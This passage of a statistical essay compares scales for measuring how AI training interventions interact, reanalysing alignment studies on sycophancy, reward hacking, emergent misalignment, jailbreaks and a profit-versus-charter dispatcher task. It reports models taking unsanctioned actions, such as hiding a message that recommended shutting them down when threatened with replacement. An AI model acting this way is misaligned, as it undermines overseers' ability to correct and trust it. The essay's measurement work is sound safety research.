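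The base models' prompts end with "Answer: (", so the next token should be A or B. For a personality test in the same format, Tice and colleagues say that the letter with the highest log-probability counts as the answer. They probably scored the main questions the same way, since they report how often a model "selects" the misaligned action. If so, each failure rate is the share of questions on which the misaligned action has the higher log-probability, which is a hard cutoff like the one in greedy decoding. No grader reads a reply, which removes one source of false interactions. Each rate is an average over eight prompts, which combine four wordings with both orders of the options.

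The interactions below are a reanalysis of the published rates. Because the table counts failures, a positive interaction means redundancy.

| | Neither | Filtering alone | Documents alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article questions, failure rate | 44.7% | 30.9% | 9.2% | 4.2% | +8.8 points |
| Article questions, log-odds | −0.21 | −0.80 | −2.29 | −3.13 | −0.25 |
| Textbook questions, failure rate | 39.6% | 21.7% | 5.9% | 4.0% | +16.0 points |
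| Textbook questions, log-odds | −0.42 | −1.28 | −2.77 | −3.18 | +0.45 |

On the article questions, filtering lowers the failure rate by 13.8 percentage points by itself but by only 5.0 points when the documents are present. Its effect is larger with the documents when measured in log-odds (0.84 versus 0.59) or as the share of failures it removes (54% versus 31%).

The redundancy in percentage points was unavoidable. The documents alone left a failure rate of 9.2%, so filtering could not have removed another 13.8 points. Even if the model with both interventions had never failed, the interaction would have been +4.6 points.

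Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds only marginal gains once the documents are in place and isn't worth the trouble. That is reasonable if the developer cares about the number of failures removed. A developer who needs failures to be as rare as possible might still find filtering worthwhile, because it halves the failures that remain.

On the textbook questions, both scales suggest redundancy. Filtering removes 17.9 points alone and 1.9 with the documents, or 0.86 and 0.41 in log-odds.

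### How certain these interactions are

The published standard errors for the article questions are 2 points for the model with neither choice and 1 point for each of the other three. If the four errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2.6 points and is about 3.3 standard errors from zero. In log-odds, the interaction is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.29, so it is less than one standard error from zero. Its 95% interval, −0.82 to +0.32, includes synergy, independence and mild redundancy. The textbook interaction is more than six standard errors from zero in points, but only about 1.6 in log-odds.

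The errors probably aren't independent, because all four models answered the same eight prompts. A better method would be to calculate the interaction separately for each prompt and measure how much the eight results vary.

A larger problem is that the errors reflect only differences in prompt wording and option order. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, and did not have the compute to repeat the runs with different random seeds, which might have given different rates. If the two higher rates varied across training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the two lower ones with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the article interaction would double to 5.2 points, and the interaction would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

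The researchers also trained versions that received the documents later, either only during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training. The two models without documents are the same in every row of this table:

| Questions | When the documents came | Documents alone | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | +8.8 | −0.25 |
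| Article | Midtraining | 6.0% | 2.3% | +10.1 | −0.41 |
| Article | Final stage | 0.9% | 2.8% | +15.7 | +1.75 |
| Textbook | Throughout | 5.9% | 4.0% | +16.0 | +0.45 |
| Textbook | Midtraining | 4.3% | 0.8% | +14.4 | −0.86 |
| Textbook | Final stage | 0.6% | 1.5% | +18.8 | +1.79 |

All six interactions are positive in percentage points, but in log-odds three are positive and three are negative. The log-odds figures are also very sensitive to small changes in very low rates. If the 0.8% in the fifth row had been 1.5%, the interaction there would have been −0.22 instead of −0.86.

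When the documents came last, filtering was associated with more failures. Filtering reduces failures when there are no documents, so this would be a crossover if it is real. But the increase on the article questions is 1.9 points, a little under two standard errors, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain it. Failures also increased on the textbook questions, but those questions test the same two models, so they don't count as a second experiment.

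### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Tice and colleagues tested the results under four system prompts. These are the rates on the article questions for models that received the documents throughout training:

| System prompt | Neither | Filtering | Documents | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
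|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering instructions only | 34.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 15.6% | +6.5 | +0.38 |
| "AI assistant" | 41.0% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 10.6% | +7.8 | +0.24 |
| "Helpful AI assistant" | 40.3% | 32.5% | 14.1% | 10.8% | +4.5 | +0.03 |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless" | 33.5% | 27.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% | +3.8 | +0.01 |

The interaction in the last row comes almost entirely from the choice of scale. Filtering lowers the log-odds of failure by 0.27 without the documents and 0.26 with them, but its effect in percentage points shrinks from 5.8 to 2.0. With answering instructions only, the interaction estimates on both scales suggest redundancy and are about two standard errors from zero.

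Changing only the system prompt moves the interaction from +0.38 to +0.01 in log-odds. A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported redundancy or independence, depending on the prompt.

### An effect that changes direction

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about AI systems that take the misaligned option. On the article questions, these documents raised the failure rate before post-training and lowered it afterwards:

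| | Without misalignment documents | With them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 50.8% | +6.1 points |
| After post-training, instructions only | 34.9% | 26.9% | −8.0 points |

The interaction is −14.1 points, or −0.62 in log-odds. It is a crossover, so no order-preserving rescaling can remove it. The two effects are about 2.7 and 3.8 standard errors from zero, again counting only variation between prompts. Under the other three system prompts, the documents lowered the rate after post-training by 12.6 to 15.7 points.

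The base models and the post-trained models received different prompts, and the researchers may have scored them differently too. To check for bias towards the first option, they plot its probability for the base models but how often it was selected for the post-trained ones. A difference in scoring matters less for a crossover than for other interactions, because each effect compares two models tested in the same way, so its direction would stay the same even if the two stages used different scales. But the different prompts, rather than the post-training, could still explain part of the reversal.

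The reversal is also less general than the table suggests. On the textbook questions, the misalignment documents made almost no difference before post-training (39.6% without them and 40.1% with them), although they lowered failures from 29.2% to 19.0% afterwards. And when the documents came late, there was no reversal at all:

| When the misalignment documents came | Effect before post-training | Effect after post-training |
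|---|---|---|
| Throughout | +6.1 points | −8.0 points |
| Midtraining | +22.5 points | +9.7 points |
| Final stage | +28.8 points | +10.8 points |

In the last two rows, post-training shrinks the harm without reversing it, in log-odds as well as in points.

Tice and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: a model with plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. That would fit the first row. However, the same model's failure rate had already dropped substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents in its training text hadn't changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this drop. With only one training run, the reversal could be a peculiarity of that model.

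Post-training also had mixed effects in the comparison of alignment documents. It lowered failures from 44.7% to 34.9% in the model with neither choice, but raised them from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model trained on alignment documents throughout, and from 0.9% to 15.2% in the model trained on them last. The researchers blame a mismatch in content, since the documents concern deception and power-seeking while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern misuse by users. The change of prompts could affect this comparison more, because each effect is measured across the two stages. Under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the second model's rate barely moved (9.2% to 9.3%), but the third model's still rose to 9.4%.

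### Consistency training in base and instruction-tuned models

Consistency training fine-tunes a model to make its outputs consistent with each other. In one version, the model writes three replies to a prompt, and the developer trains it on the reply it gave the highest average log-probability. The method needs no human labels, but it may reinforce bad behavior along with good.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models that they had first fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

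- **Sycophancy.** The model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The training examples, about 20 of them, all showed the model confirming correct answers.
- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model judges restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance.
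- **Emergent misalignment.** The model gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.

The experiment included the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each change in the next table is an average over 25 runs, covering five consistency training methods, each run with five random seeds. The starting rates are averages across models, with standard deviations in brackets.

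| Behaviour | Change in base model | Change in instruction-tuned model | Interaction | Starting rate, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 | −20.0 | 77.6% (28.5) |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 | +1.1 | 76.1% (12.9) |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 | 40.3% (9.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 | +2.3 | 18.0% (19.0) |

Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning strongly protects against the rise in sycophancy. But the instruction-tuned model might have shown no rise because it already agreed with nearly every wrong answer. Each model's starting rate is needed to tell these explanations apart.

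In the published figures, the base model's rate rose by 19.8 points, so it started at 80.2% or below. If it rose from 60% to 79.8%, for example, its log-odds increased by 0.97. The same increase in log-odds would add less than one point to the instruction-tuned model's rate only if that model had started above about 98% or below about 1%.

Random variation between runs widens these limits. Changes in sycophancy under a single method had standard deviations of around 15 points, so an average of 25 runs has a standard error of about 3 points. The instruction-tuned model's true sycophancy could therefore have risen by almost 6 points, which would require a starting level above about 90% or below about 4%.

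The best method for the instruction-tuned model cut its sycophancy by 6.0 points, so it can't have started below 6%, which rules out a floor effect. A ceiling effect is still possible. Starting sycophancy averaged 77.6% across runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so some runs must have started above 88%, possibly including the instruction-tuned model's. If that model started at 95%, consistency training could have had much the same effect on both models in log-odds. If it started at 50%, the protection is real in both percentage points and log-odds.

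The results from the other models are another reason to be careful about crediting instruction tuning. Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.1 points across all five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The two Llama models averaged +19.8 and −0.2, so the other three must have averaged about +0.3. Judging by their names, two of these three (Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) are also base models. The large rise may therefore be particular to the Llama base model, or to a low starting rate that left it more room to get worse.

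Reward hacking has the opposite problem, since an interaction near zero in percentage points may not be near zero in log-odds. In a worked example, Africa and Mani put the base model's starting rate at about 76%. A fall of 16 points would bring it to 60%, a change of −0.75 in log-odds. For the instruction-tuned model, 86% to 93% of the candidate replies generated before consistency training were reward hacks. If its starting rate on the test was 90%, a fall of 14.9 points would bring it to 75.1%, a change of −1.09 in log-odds. Measured in log-odds, consistency training would then have worked better on the instruction-tuned model. However, the difference is well within the range of chance, and the 90% is uncertain because the candidate replies answered different prompts from the test.

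Some of the units are also doubtful. The paper defines its changes as percentage points, but in another experiment, on reward hacking, it reports a 39.0% fall from a starting rate of 22.78%, which is impossible in percentage points. The sycophancy figures are consistent with the five-model average, so they are probably percentage points.

The effect of consistency training reversed more clearly with model size. It lowered reward hacking by an average of 9.1 points in the smaller models, but raised it by 23.0 points in Llama's two 70-billion-parameter models, with an increase in all ten runs. However, the large models had only one seed each, and the researchers trained them with different settings.

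For emergent misalignment, the size of the effect depended on the pass mark. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani recalculated the rates with other cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Average change in misaligned replies | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
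| 30 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |

The direction is the same at every cutoff, but the average effect is four times as large at a cutoff of 40 as at 20. (The repeated values suggest that GPT-4o gave nearly all its scores in multiples of ten.) An interaction calculated in points from these labels could easily change with the cutoff too.

### Persona pretraining and safety examples

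Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach a model its values from the start of pretraining. They wrote a constitution setting out those values, had another model write short first-person comments on pretraining documents in light of it, and inserted the comments into about 10% of the documents. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in the final stage, some in both and some not at all. The main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

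The researchers then varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. For moral dilemmas with a safe and a risky option, they compared the log-probabilities of the options and counted how often the model favoured the risky one. They used log-probabilities because small models often hedge or refuse when asked to answer in their own words. For jailbreaks, they sampled five replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply complied.

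Adding safety examples sharply reduced jailbreak success but had little effect on the choices in the dilemmas. A 5% share of safety examples was enough for most of the reduction. The graded and judged measures don't necessarily conflict, since the safety examples taught models to refuse harmful requests, and the dilemmas didn't involve such requests.

Models that had seen the comments from the start did better on the dilemmas at every share of safety examples, and all models that had seen them at any stage were harder to jailbreak than those that hadn't, so the effect of the comments never changed direction. Whether the effect shrank can depend on the measurement scale.

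Minder and colleagues calculated one interaction directly. They made two versions of the post-training data with the same prompts, one with the original answers and one with answers written in the voice of the pretraining comments. They measured how much the matching version improved a model that had seen the comments from the start, then subtracted how much it improved a model that had never seen them. The difference is the interaction, and a positive value means synergy because they measured improvements.

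The synergy was clearly positive for the dilemmas and much smaller for jailbreaks and for a multiple-choice test on the constitution. On the dilemmas, the values taught in pretraining affected the model's choices only when post-training used the matching voice. The synergy is therefore a borderline case, because a change of scale could remove it if the comments had even a small benefit without that voice.

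In a later experiment, all the post-trained models had an attack success rate of about 2% on one set of plainly worded harmful requests. After the researchers trained them further on chemistry lessons, the rates rose to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Replaying safety examples during this training (5% as many as the chemistry examples) kept every model at about 2%. With rates this close to the floor, the models looked alike, even though some lost their safeguards much more easily than others. The chemistry training may have exposed existing differences or created new ones, and the success rates aren't enough to tell which.

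On the dilemmas, introducing the comments from the start instead of only at the end helped more in the larger models. The advantage was about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the 3-billion-parameter models also trained on five times as much text. On jailbreaks, the difference between the two approaches stayed about the same. These results come from a single configuration and seed, so part of the growth could be chance.

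### Midtraining against conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues, whose models act as shipping dispatchers, also tested what happens when fine-tuning contradicts midtraining. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these (2%) with examples that favoured the motive opposed to the midtraining. They tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

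| Midtraining | Choices that fit the midtraining, no conflicting examples | With 2% conflicting examples | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | −4.1 |
| Profit | 92% | 46% | −2.6 |

On both scales, the conflicting examples had a larger effect on the charter-trained model. The researchers conclude that a tiny fraction of conflicting data can erase the effects of midtraining.

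The table doesn't quite establish this, because its two rows used opposite kinds of conflicting example. A two-by-two comparison would compare both models with and without the same 2% of profit-favouring examples. The headline results give three of the four rates, leaving out the profit-trained model's rate with these examples. Without them, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model at most 8%. With them, the charter-trained model followed it 13% of the time.

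The effect of midtraining must have fallen from at least 82 percentage points to at most 13. In log-odds, the size of the change depends on the fourth rate, which is how often the profit-trained model still followed the charter. If that rate was 5%, the effect of midtraining fell from at least 4.6 to about 1.0. If it was only 0.14%, the effect could still be 4.6, and the midtraining and the conflicting examples would be independent on that scale. In either case, a rate of 13% is a failure for a company that wants dispatchers to follow the charter.

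After fine-tuning without conflicting examples, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew even when that crew cost much more than the cheapest one. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the model chose the charter's crew less often as the price gap grew. A test with small price differences would therefore have shown less damage from the conflicting examples than one with large differences.

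Questions about the charter would have shown almost no difference between the two charter-trained models. In conversation, their answers about the charter's rules were about equally accurate, and their answers favored following rules over making a profit at similar rates.

For the two charter rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, gained more than Gemma 3 27B on both scales. The gain described earlier for GLM-4.5-Air (from 19% to 53%) is 34 points, or 1.57 in log-odds. In Gemma 3 27B, the charter documents raised compliance from 26% to 37%, which is 11 points, or 0.51 in log-odds. The choice of scale makes little difference here because none of the four rates is close to 0% or 100%.

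The documents' effect on the five demonstrated rules is harder to assess because compliance with those rules was near the 100% ceiling. If compliance was 99% without the documents, the same increase of 1.57 in log-odds would raise it to 99.8%. The researchers would have needed at least 1,500 test cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The most convincing interaction in the study is between charter midtraining and the method of fine-tuning. Using Gemma 4 26B, the researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, both on examples that fitted either motive. Charter midtraining raised the rate of charter-following choices over a control model by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought.

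A floor effect is unlikely to explain the smaller gain in the models trained by reinforcement learning. A 34-point gain equals at least 1.4 in log-odds anywhere on the scale, and an 8-point gain would have to run from roughly 3% to 11% to match it. These models followed the charter far more often than that, since they chose profit by only a small majority. Reinforcement learning therefore weakened the effect of midtraining in both percentage points and log-odds, although most conditions in the study had only one training run.

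## The choice between percentage points, log-odds and rank order

The four models that Tice and colleagues trained with and without filtering and alignment documents showed redundancy on the article questions in percentage points, but no clear interaction in log-odds. Both calculations were correct, but each scale sets its own standard for "no interaction". Suppose 20% of replies fail with neither training choice and 10% fail with either one alone:

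| Scale | Failure rate with both choices that counts as no interaction |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% |
| Log-odds | 4.7% |
| Rank order | Any rate below 10% |

If 2% of replies failed with both choices, an evaluator would report redundancy in percentage points and synergy in log-odds. An evaluator who trusted only the order of the four rates couldn't rule out independence.

### Percentage points and the number of failures

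If every failure does about the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of failures, which percentage points measure directly. Suppose a developer runs two products that each receive a million harmful requests. The developer can apply A and B to only one product each, and must decide whether to apply both to the same one. If both go to the same product, the products' failure rates add up to p00 + p11. If each product gets one, the rates add up to p10 + p01. The first sum minus the second is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, which is the interaction in percentage points.

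Suppose the failure rate is 20% with neither choice, 10% with either one alone and 5% with both. Combining the choices leaves 250,000 failures and spreading them leaves 200,000, so the developer should spread them. The interaction is +5 percentage points but only +0.06 in log-odds, and a developer who looked only at the log-odds would conclude that the decision hardly matters.

Epidemiologists reason about disease in the same way. According to *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, two risk factors are independent in this sense when the number of cases doesn't depend on how much they act together. If together they produce more hospital admissions than the sum of their separate effects, health services have to cope with the extra patients. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* describes the additive scale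 as better for deciding where to direct treatments, but notes that guidelines suggest reporting a multiplicative scale as well. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* points out that many epidemiologists still test for interaction on the multiplicative scale because their usual regression models do so by default.

However, the argument holds only if harm is proportional to the number of failures. If an attacker needs only one set of weapon instructions and can try 1,000 times, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% barely helps, because the attacker still succeeds nearly every time. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 10%, even though the rate falls by only 0.09 percentage points.

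The test's failure rates also have to match those in real use. In the earlier calculations, the same two training choices had a large interaction in percentage points on hard prompts and almost none on very easy ones. An evaluator may therefore need another scale to predict harm in deployment from test results.

An interaction in points is also weak evidence about mechanism. Suppose A prevents half of all failures and B prevents half of the rest. The rates are again 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, and the interaction is +5 points even though neither choice interferes with the other. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, accepts the additive scale for public health but argues for a multiplicative one when early risks create a vulnerable group on which later factors act. Pretraining and post-training also happen in sequence, so a similar argument could apply to them. But *Absence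 of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* warns against drawing strong conclusions about biology from a statistical interaction on either scale.

### Log-odds and changes from different starting points

Rises in misbehaviour from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first is a much more significant change. In log-odds, the rises are 1.65 and 0.16. Log-odds treat every doubling of the odds as an equal change, whether the rate goes from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to about 98%, and the paper considers this desirable.

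Log-odds are useful when base rates differ widely, as they did in an experiment that put 23 models into 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. Llama 3.3 70B took the unapproved action in 7,107 of 7,118 runs in one workplace and in 9 of 3,113 in another. No factor could add ten percentage points to both rates, but a factor could double the odds in both.

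The researchers varied 12 features of these workplaces. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals, such as a threat to replace it. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions. For each run, the software picked a value for every factor at random and independently of the others. The statistical model is

**log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)**

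where F₁ is the value of the first factor and c₁(F₁) is the amount that this value adds to the log-odds. When the researchers pooled data, they gave each pairing of a model and a workplace its own starting level b, but assumed that each factor had the same effect in all of them. They estimated the effects by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior assumption about their likely size and update it with the data.

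Across 628,653 runs, GPT-5 labelled 21% of outcomes as unsanctioned. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the company's, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted behaviour about equally well. More capable models were not more influenced by strategic factors overall, although they seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts. These are effects of a model's surroundings rather than its training.

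The study's main statistical model assumes that effects add up in log-odds, so its results don't show that they do. Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test of interactions, which checked whether the prospect of a misdeed succeeding had a larger effect when the model had a goal, when nobody was checking its actions, or when it had particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and didn't look further, partly because interactions are harder to estimate than main effects.

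They also tested how well the model fitted by running the same settings 30 times for a few pairings to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. Even a fuller regression that included details of each workplace captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor model often captured much less. Some of the rest could come from interactions or from details that neither regression included.

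For a choice between two tokens, log-odds are the natural scale, because they equal the difference between the token logits. With three tokens this breaks down. Suppose a reply can open with "Sorry", "Sure" or "Here", all equally likely at first. Choice A lowers the token logit of "Sure" by 3, and choice B lowers that of "Here" by 3, whether or not the other choice is present:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
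|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sorry" | 33.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 90.9% | +26.7 points |
| Log-odds of "Sorry" | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 2.31 | +1.71 |

The effects of A and B on the token logits add up exactly, but their combined effect on the refusal log-odds is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. This is because the model can still comply by opening with "Here" after A alone, or with "Sure" after B alone. Real training changes millions of weights, so its effects may not add up in token logits either.

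Wagenmakers and colleagues make a similar point about psychology. In one standard theory of quick decisions, people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The rate at which they gather it, called the drift rate, is nonlinearly related to response time, so effects could add up in drift rate but not in response time. Drift rate may itself be a nonlinear function of neural firing rate, and the effects might not add up in firing rate either. Each level is a real part of the process, so there may be no single proper scale.

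An evaluator can still use log-odds for the statistics and then translate the result into failures. In *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd distinguish the "scale of estimation" from the "scale of interest", and note that odds ratios have little meaning for policy. They describe a method, credited to Puhani, that compares the predicted outcome with and without the interaction term. In the opening example, additive log-odds predict a failure rate of 4.7% with both choices. If the observed rate is 2%, there are 27,000 fewer failures per million requests than predicted, which is a synergy. The same 2% is a redundancy under additive percentage points, with 20,000 more failures per million than predicted, so a reader needs to know which prediction the evaluator used.

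### Rank order and additive conjoint measurement

The strictest position, which follows from Loftus's argument, is that if nobody knows the curve connecting a model's leaning to its refusal rate, the only safe conclusions are those that hold for every rising curve. An evaluator who relies only on rank order can't pick the wrong curve, because the method doesn't use one. Using additive conjoint measurement, the theory behind this approach, the evaluator checks whether each training choice can be given a score so that the summed scores rank the models in the same order as their measured rates.

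In a two-by-two experiment, if A raises the refusal rate both with and without B, and B raises it both with and without A, additive scores that reproduce the rank order always exist. For example, if the refusal rate is 1% with neither choice, 2% with A, 3% with B and 99% with both, scoring A as 1 and B as 2 gives totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are in the right order. The test therefore can't distinguish this synergy from independence. It detects only crossovers, where a choice's effect changes direction, and cases where a choice has an effect in one condition but exactly none in the other.

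A larger design gives a stronger test. The earlier table with three amounts of documents and three of preference training had no additive solution when much preference training alone gave 55%. If that rate is 40%, there is one. The scores for each amount are in brackets, and each cell shows the refusal rate and the total score:

| | No preference training (0) | Some (2) | Much (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
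| **No documents (0)** | 10%, total 0 | 35%, total 2 | 40%, total 3 |
| **Some documents (4)** | 45%, total 4 | 50%, total 6 | 65%, total 7 |
| **Many documents (6)** | 50%, total 6 | 70%, total 8 | 90%, total 9 |

The totals rise in the same order as the rates, and the two cells at 50% have the same total. A computer can search for such scores in a table of any size by treating every comparison of two cells as an inequality. If no set of scores satisfies all the inequalities, no order-preserving scale makes the effects additive.

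Passing the test doesn't prove that the effects are really additive. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that any data with an additive description can also be given a non-additive one by changing the scale. The scores also don't measure how many failures a developer would prevent.

A small sampling error can change the order of two cells. The earlier table failed partly because 55% is above 50% and 70% is above 65%. With 500 independent replies per model, the margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% is about ±6 points, so neither of these 5-point differences would be secure. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) presents a statistical test for removable interactions. *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) provides software that checks pass-or-fail data for double cancellation and for a simpler condition, that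 each factor's levels keep the same order at every level of the other factor. A grader that makes more mistakes on one model than on another can also change the order, and these tests don't correct for that.

A compromise is to fix the scale but leave the size of each step free. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* does this for two drugs given at several doses. It converts cell survival to log-odds and fits two surfaces. Both are constrained so that more of either drug never increases survival, and one is also constrained so that the two drugs' effects are additive. The gap between the surfaces shows the doses at which the drugs reinforce or weaken each other. Developers could use the same method to compare several amounts of two kinds of training. This would detect removable synergies, but the result would depend on log-odds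 being the right scale.

### Choosing a scale and reporting the results

An evaluator should choose a scale that suits the question and name it before seeing the results. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many failures a second training method would prevent on known traffic. Log-odds suit comparisons of changes in refusal across models or prompts with very different starting rates, provided the report describes additivity as an assumption. To claim that two methods interact on any reasonable scale, the evaluator needs a crossover or a larger design. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions and statistical approach in advance, and they disclose that they later changed the baseline of one measure.

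The report should also give all four rates, with the number of replies behind each. A reader can then calculate the interaction on any scale, which the headline results of the shipping-dispatcher study didn't allow because they left out one rate. Here is an example with 1,000 independent replies per model:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
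| Failures | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 | |
| Failure rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2% | +2.0 points (±3.7) |
| Log-odds of failure | −1.39 | −2.20 | −2.20 | −3.89 | −0.88 (±0.55) |

The evaluator can report synergy in log-odds, no clear interaction in percentage points, and no crossover. Showing only one row could make the same experiment look decisive or empty. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend trying several plausible scales and checking whether the pattern also holds in groups with high, medium and low scores. If the pattern holds, the conclusion depends less on the choice of scale.

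They also describe a method called matching. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, researchers first find the study time each person needs to recall half of a list after an hour, then vary the delay. An alignment evaluator could adjust the difficulty of the prompts until models with and without B both fail half the time, then add A to each. If the failure rate falls to 30% in one model and 20% in the other, A has a larger effect in the second on every order-preserving scale. But the two models would be answering different prompts, so the evaluator would have to rule out the difference in prompts as the cause.

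### Refitting without saturated cells

Log-odds don't remove every ceiling problem. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model versions on school mathematics in 15 languages. The study measures capability, not alignment, but it includes a useful check for ceilings. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage was smaller for larger models. In log-odds, the advantage of one standard deviation more text (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.77 for a model of average size without reasoning and 0.51 for a model about 3.6 times larger.

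A ceiling could produce this pattern if large models had almost no room to improve in English. Accuracy was above 90% in 25% of the combinations of model and language. A logistic model allows for flattening near 100%, but not for a ceiling below it. The study counts an answer as wrong if the software can't find it in the required format. If that happened to 3% of otherwise correct answers, no model could score above 97%. A true language gap of 1.0 in log-odds would then appear as 0.95 for a model with true accuracies of 50% and 73% in the two languages, but as only 0.50 for one with 95% and 98%.

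Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore refitted the model without the strongest systems:

| Data included | Model versions | Cells above 90% | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |
| Only cells at or below 90% | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |

They attribute a quarter to a third of the original interaction to the ceiling and consider the rest genuine. They don't rely on the last row, because dropping cells based on their scores biases the estimate, much as choosing hard prompts by their results does.

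The remaining 20 models still range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, but they differ from the full set in other ways. The estimated effect of model size fell from 1.77 to 1.32, and too few models were left to test the effect of reasoning. Some of the drop from −0.265 to −0.188 could therefore reflect the change of models. The −0.188 estimate also has a margin of about ±0.085, so the ceiling's share of the drop is uncertain.

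An alignment evaluator can't drop a saturated cell from a two-by-two experiment, because calculating the interaction requires all four cells. But the evaluator can use a separate model to identify easy categories of prompts, drop those categories for all four models, and recalculate the interaction. If the interaction is no longer significant, it may still be real, because the smaller data set may be too small to detect it. In simulations, Simonsohn (2014) found in *Ceiling Effects and Replications* that dropping scores at the limit could cut the chance of detecting a real effect from 50% to 20%.

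Simonsohn prefers to look at the whole distribution of scores. He examined two failed replications of experiments in which thoughts of cleanliness seemed to soften moral judgments. About 41% of the replication answers were at the top of the scale, compared with 23% in the original. A ceiling hides differences only at the top, so a real effect should still have been visible among the lower answers. In the second replication, about 60% of the answers were in the range where the original effect had been largest, but the two groups didn't differ. The original author, Simone Schnall, replied that a null result with so many extreme scores is inconclusive.

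The evaluator can compare the four trained models' refusal rates prompt by prompt. If A helps on difficult prompts only when B is absent, and the models with B still fail many of those prompts, a ceiling on refusal can't explain the difference in A's effect.
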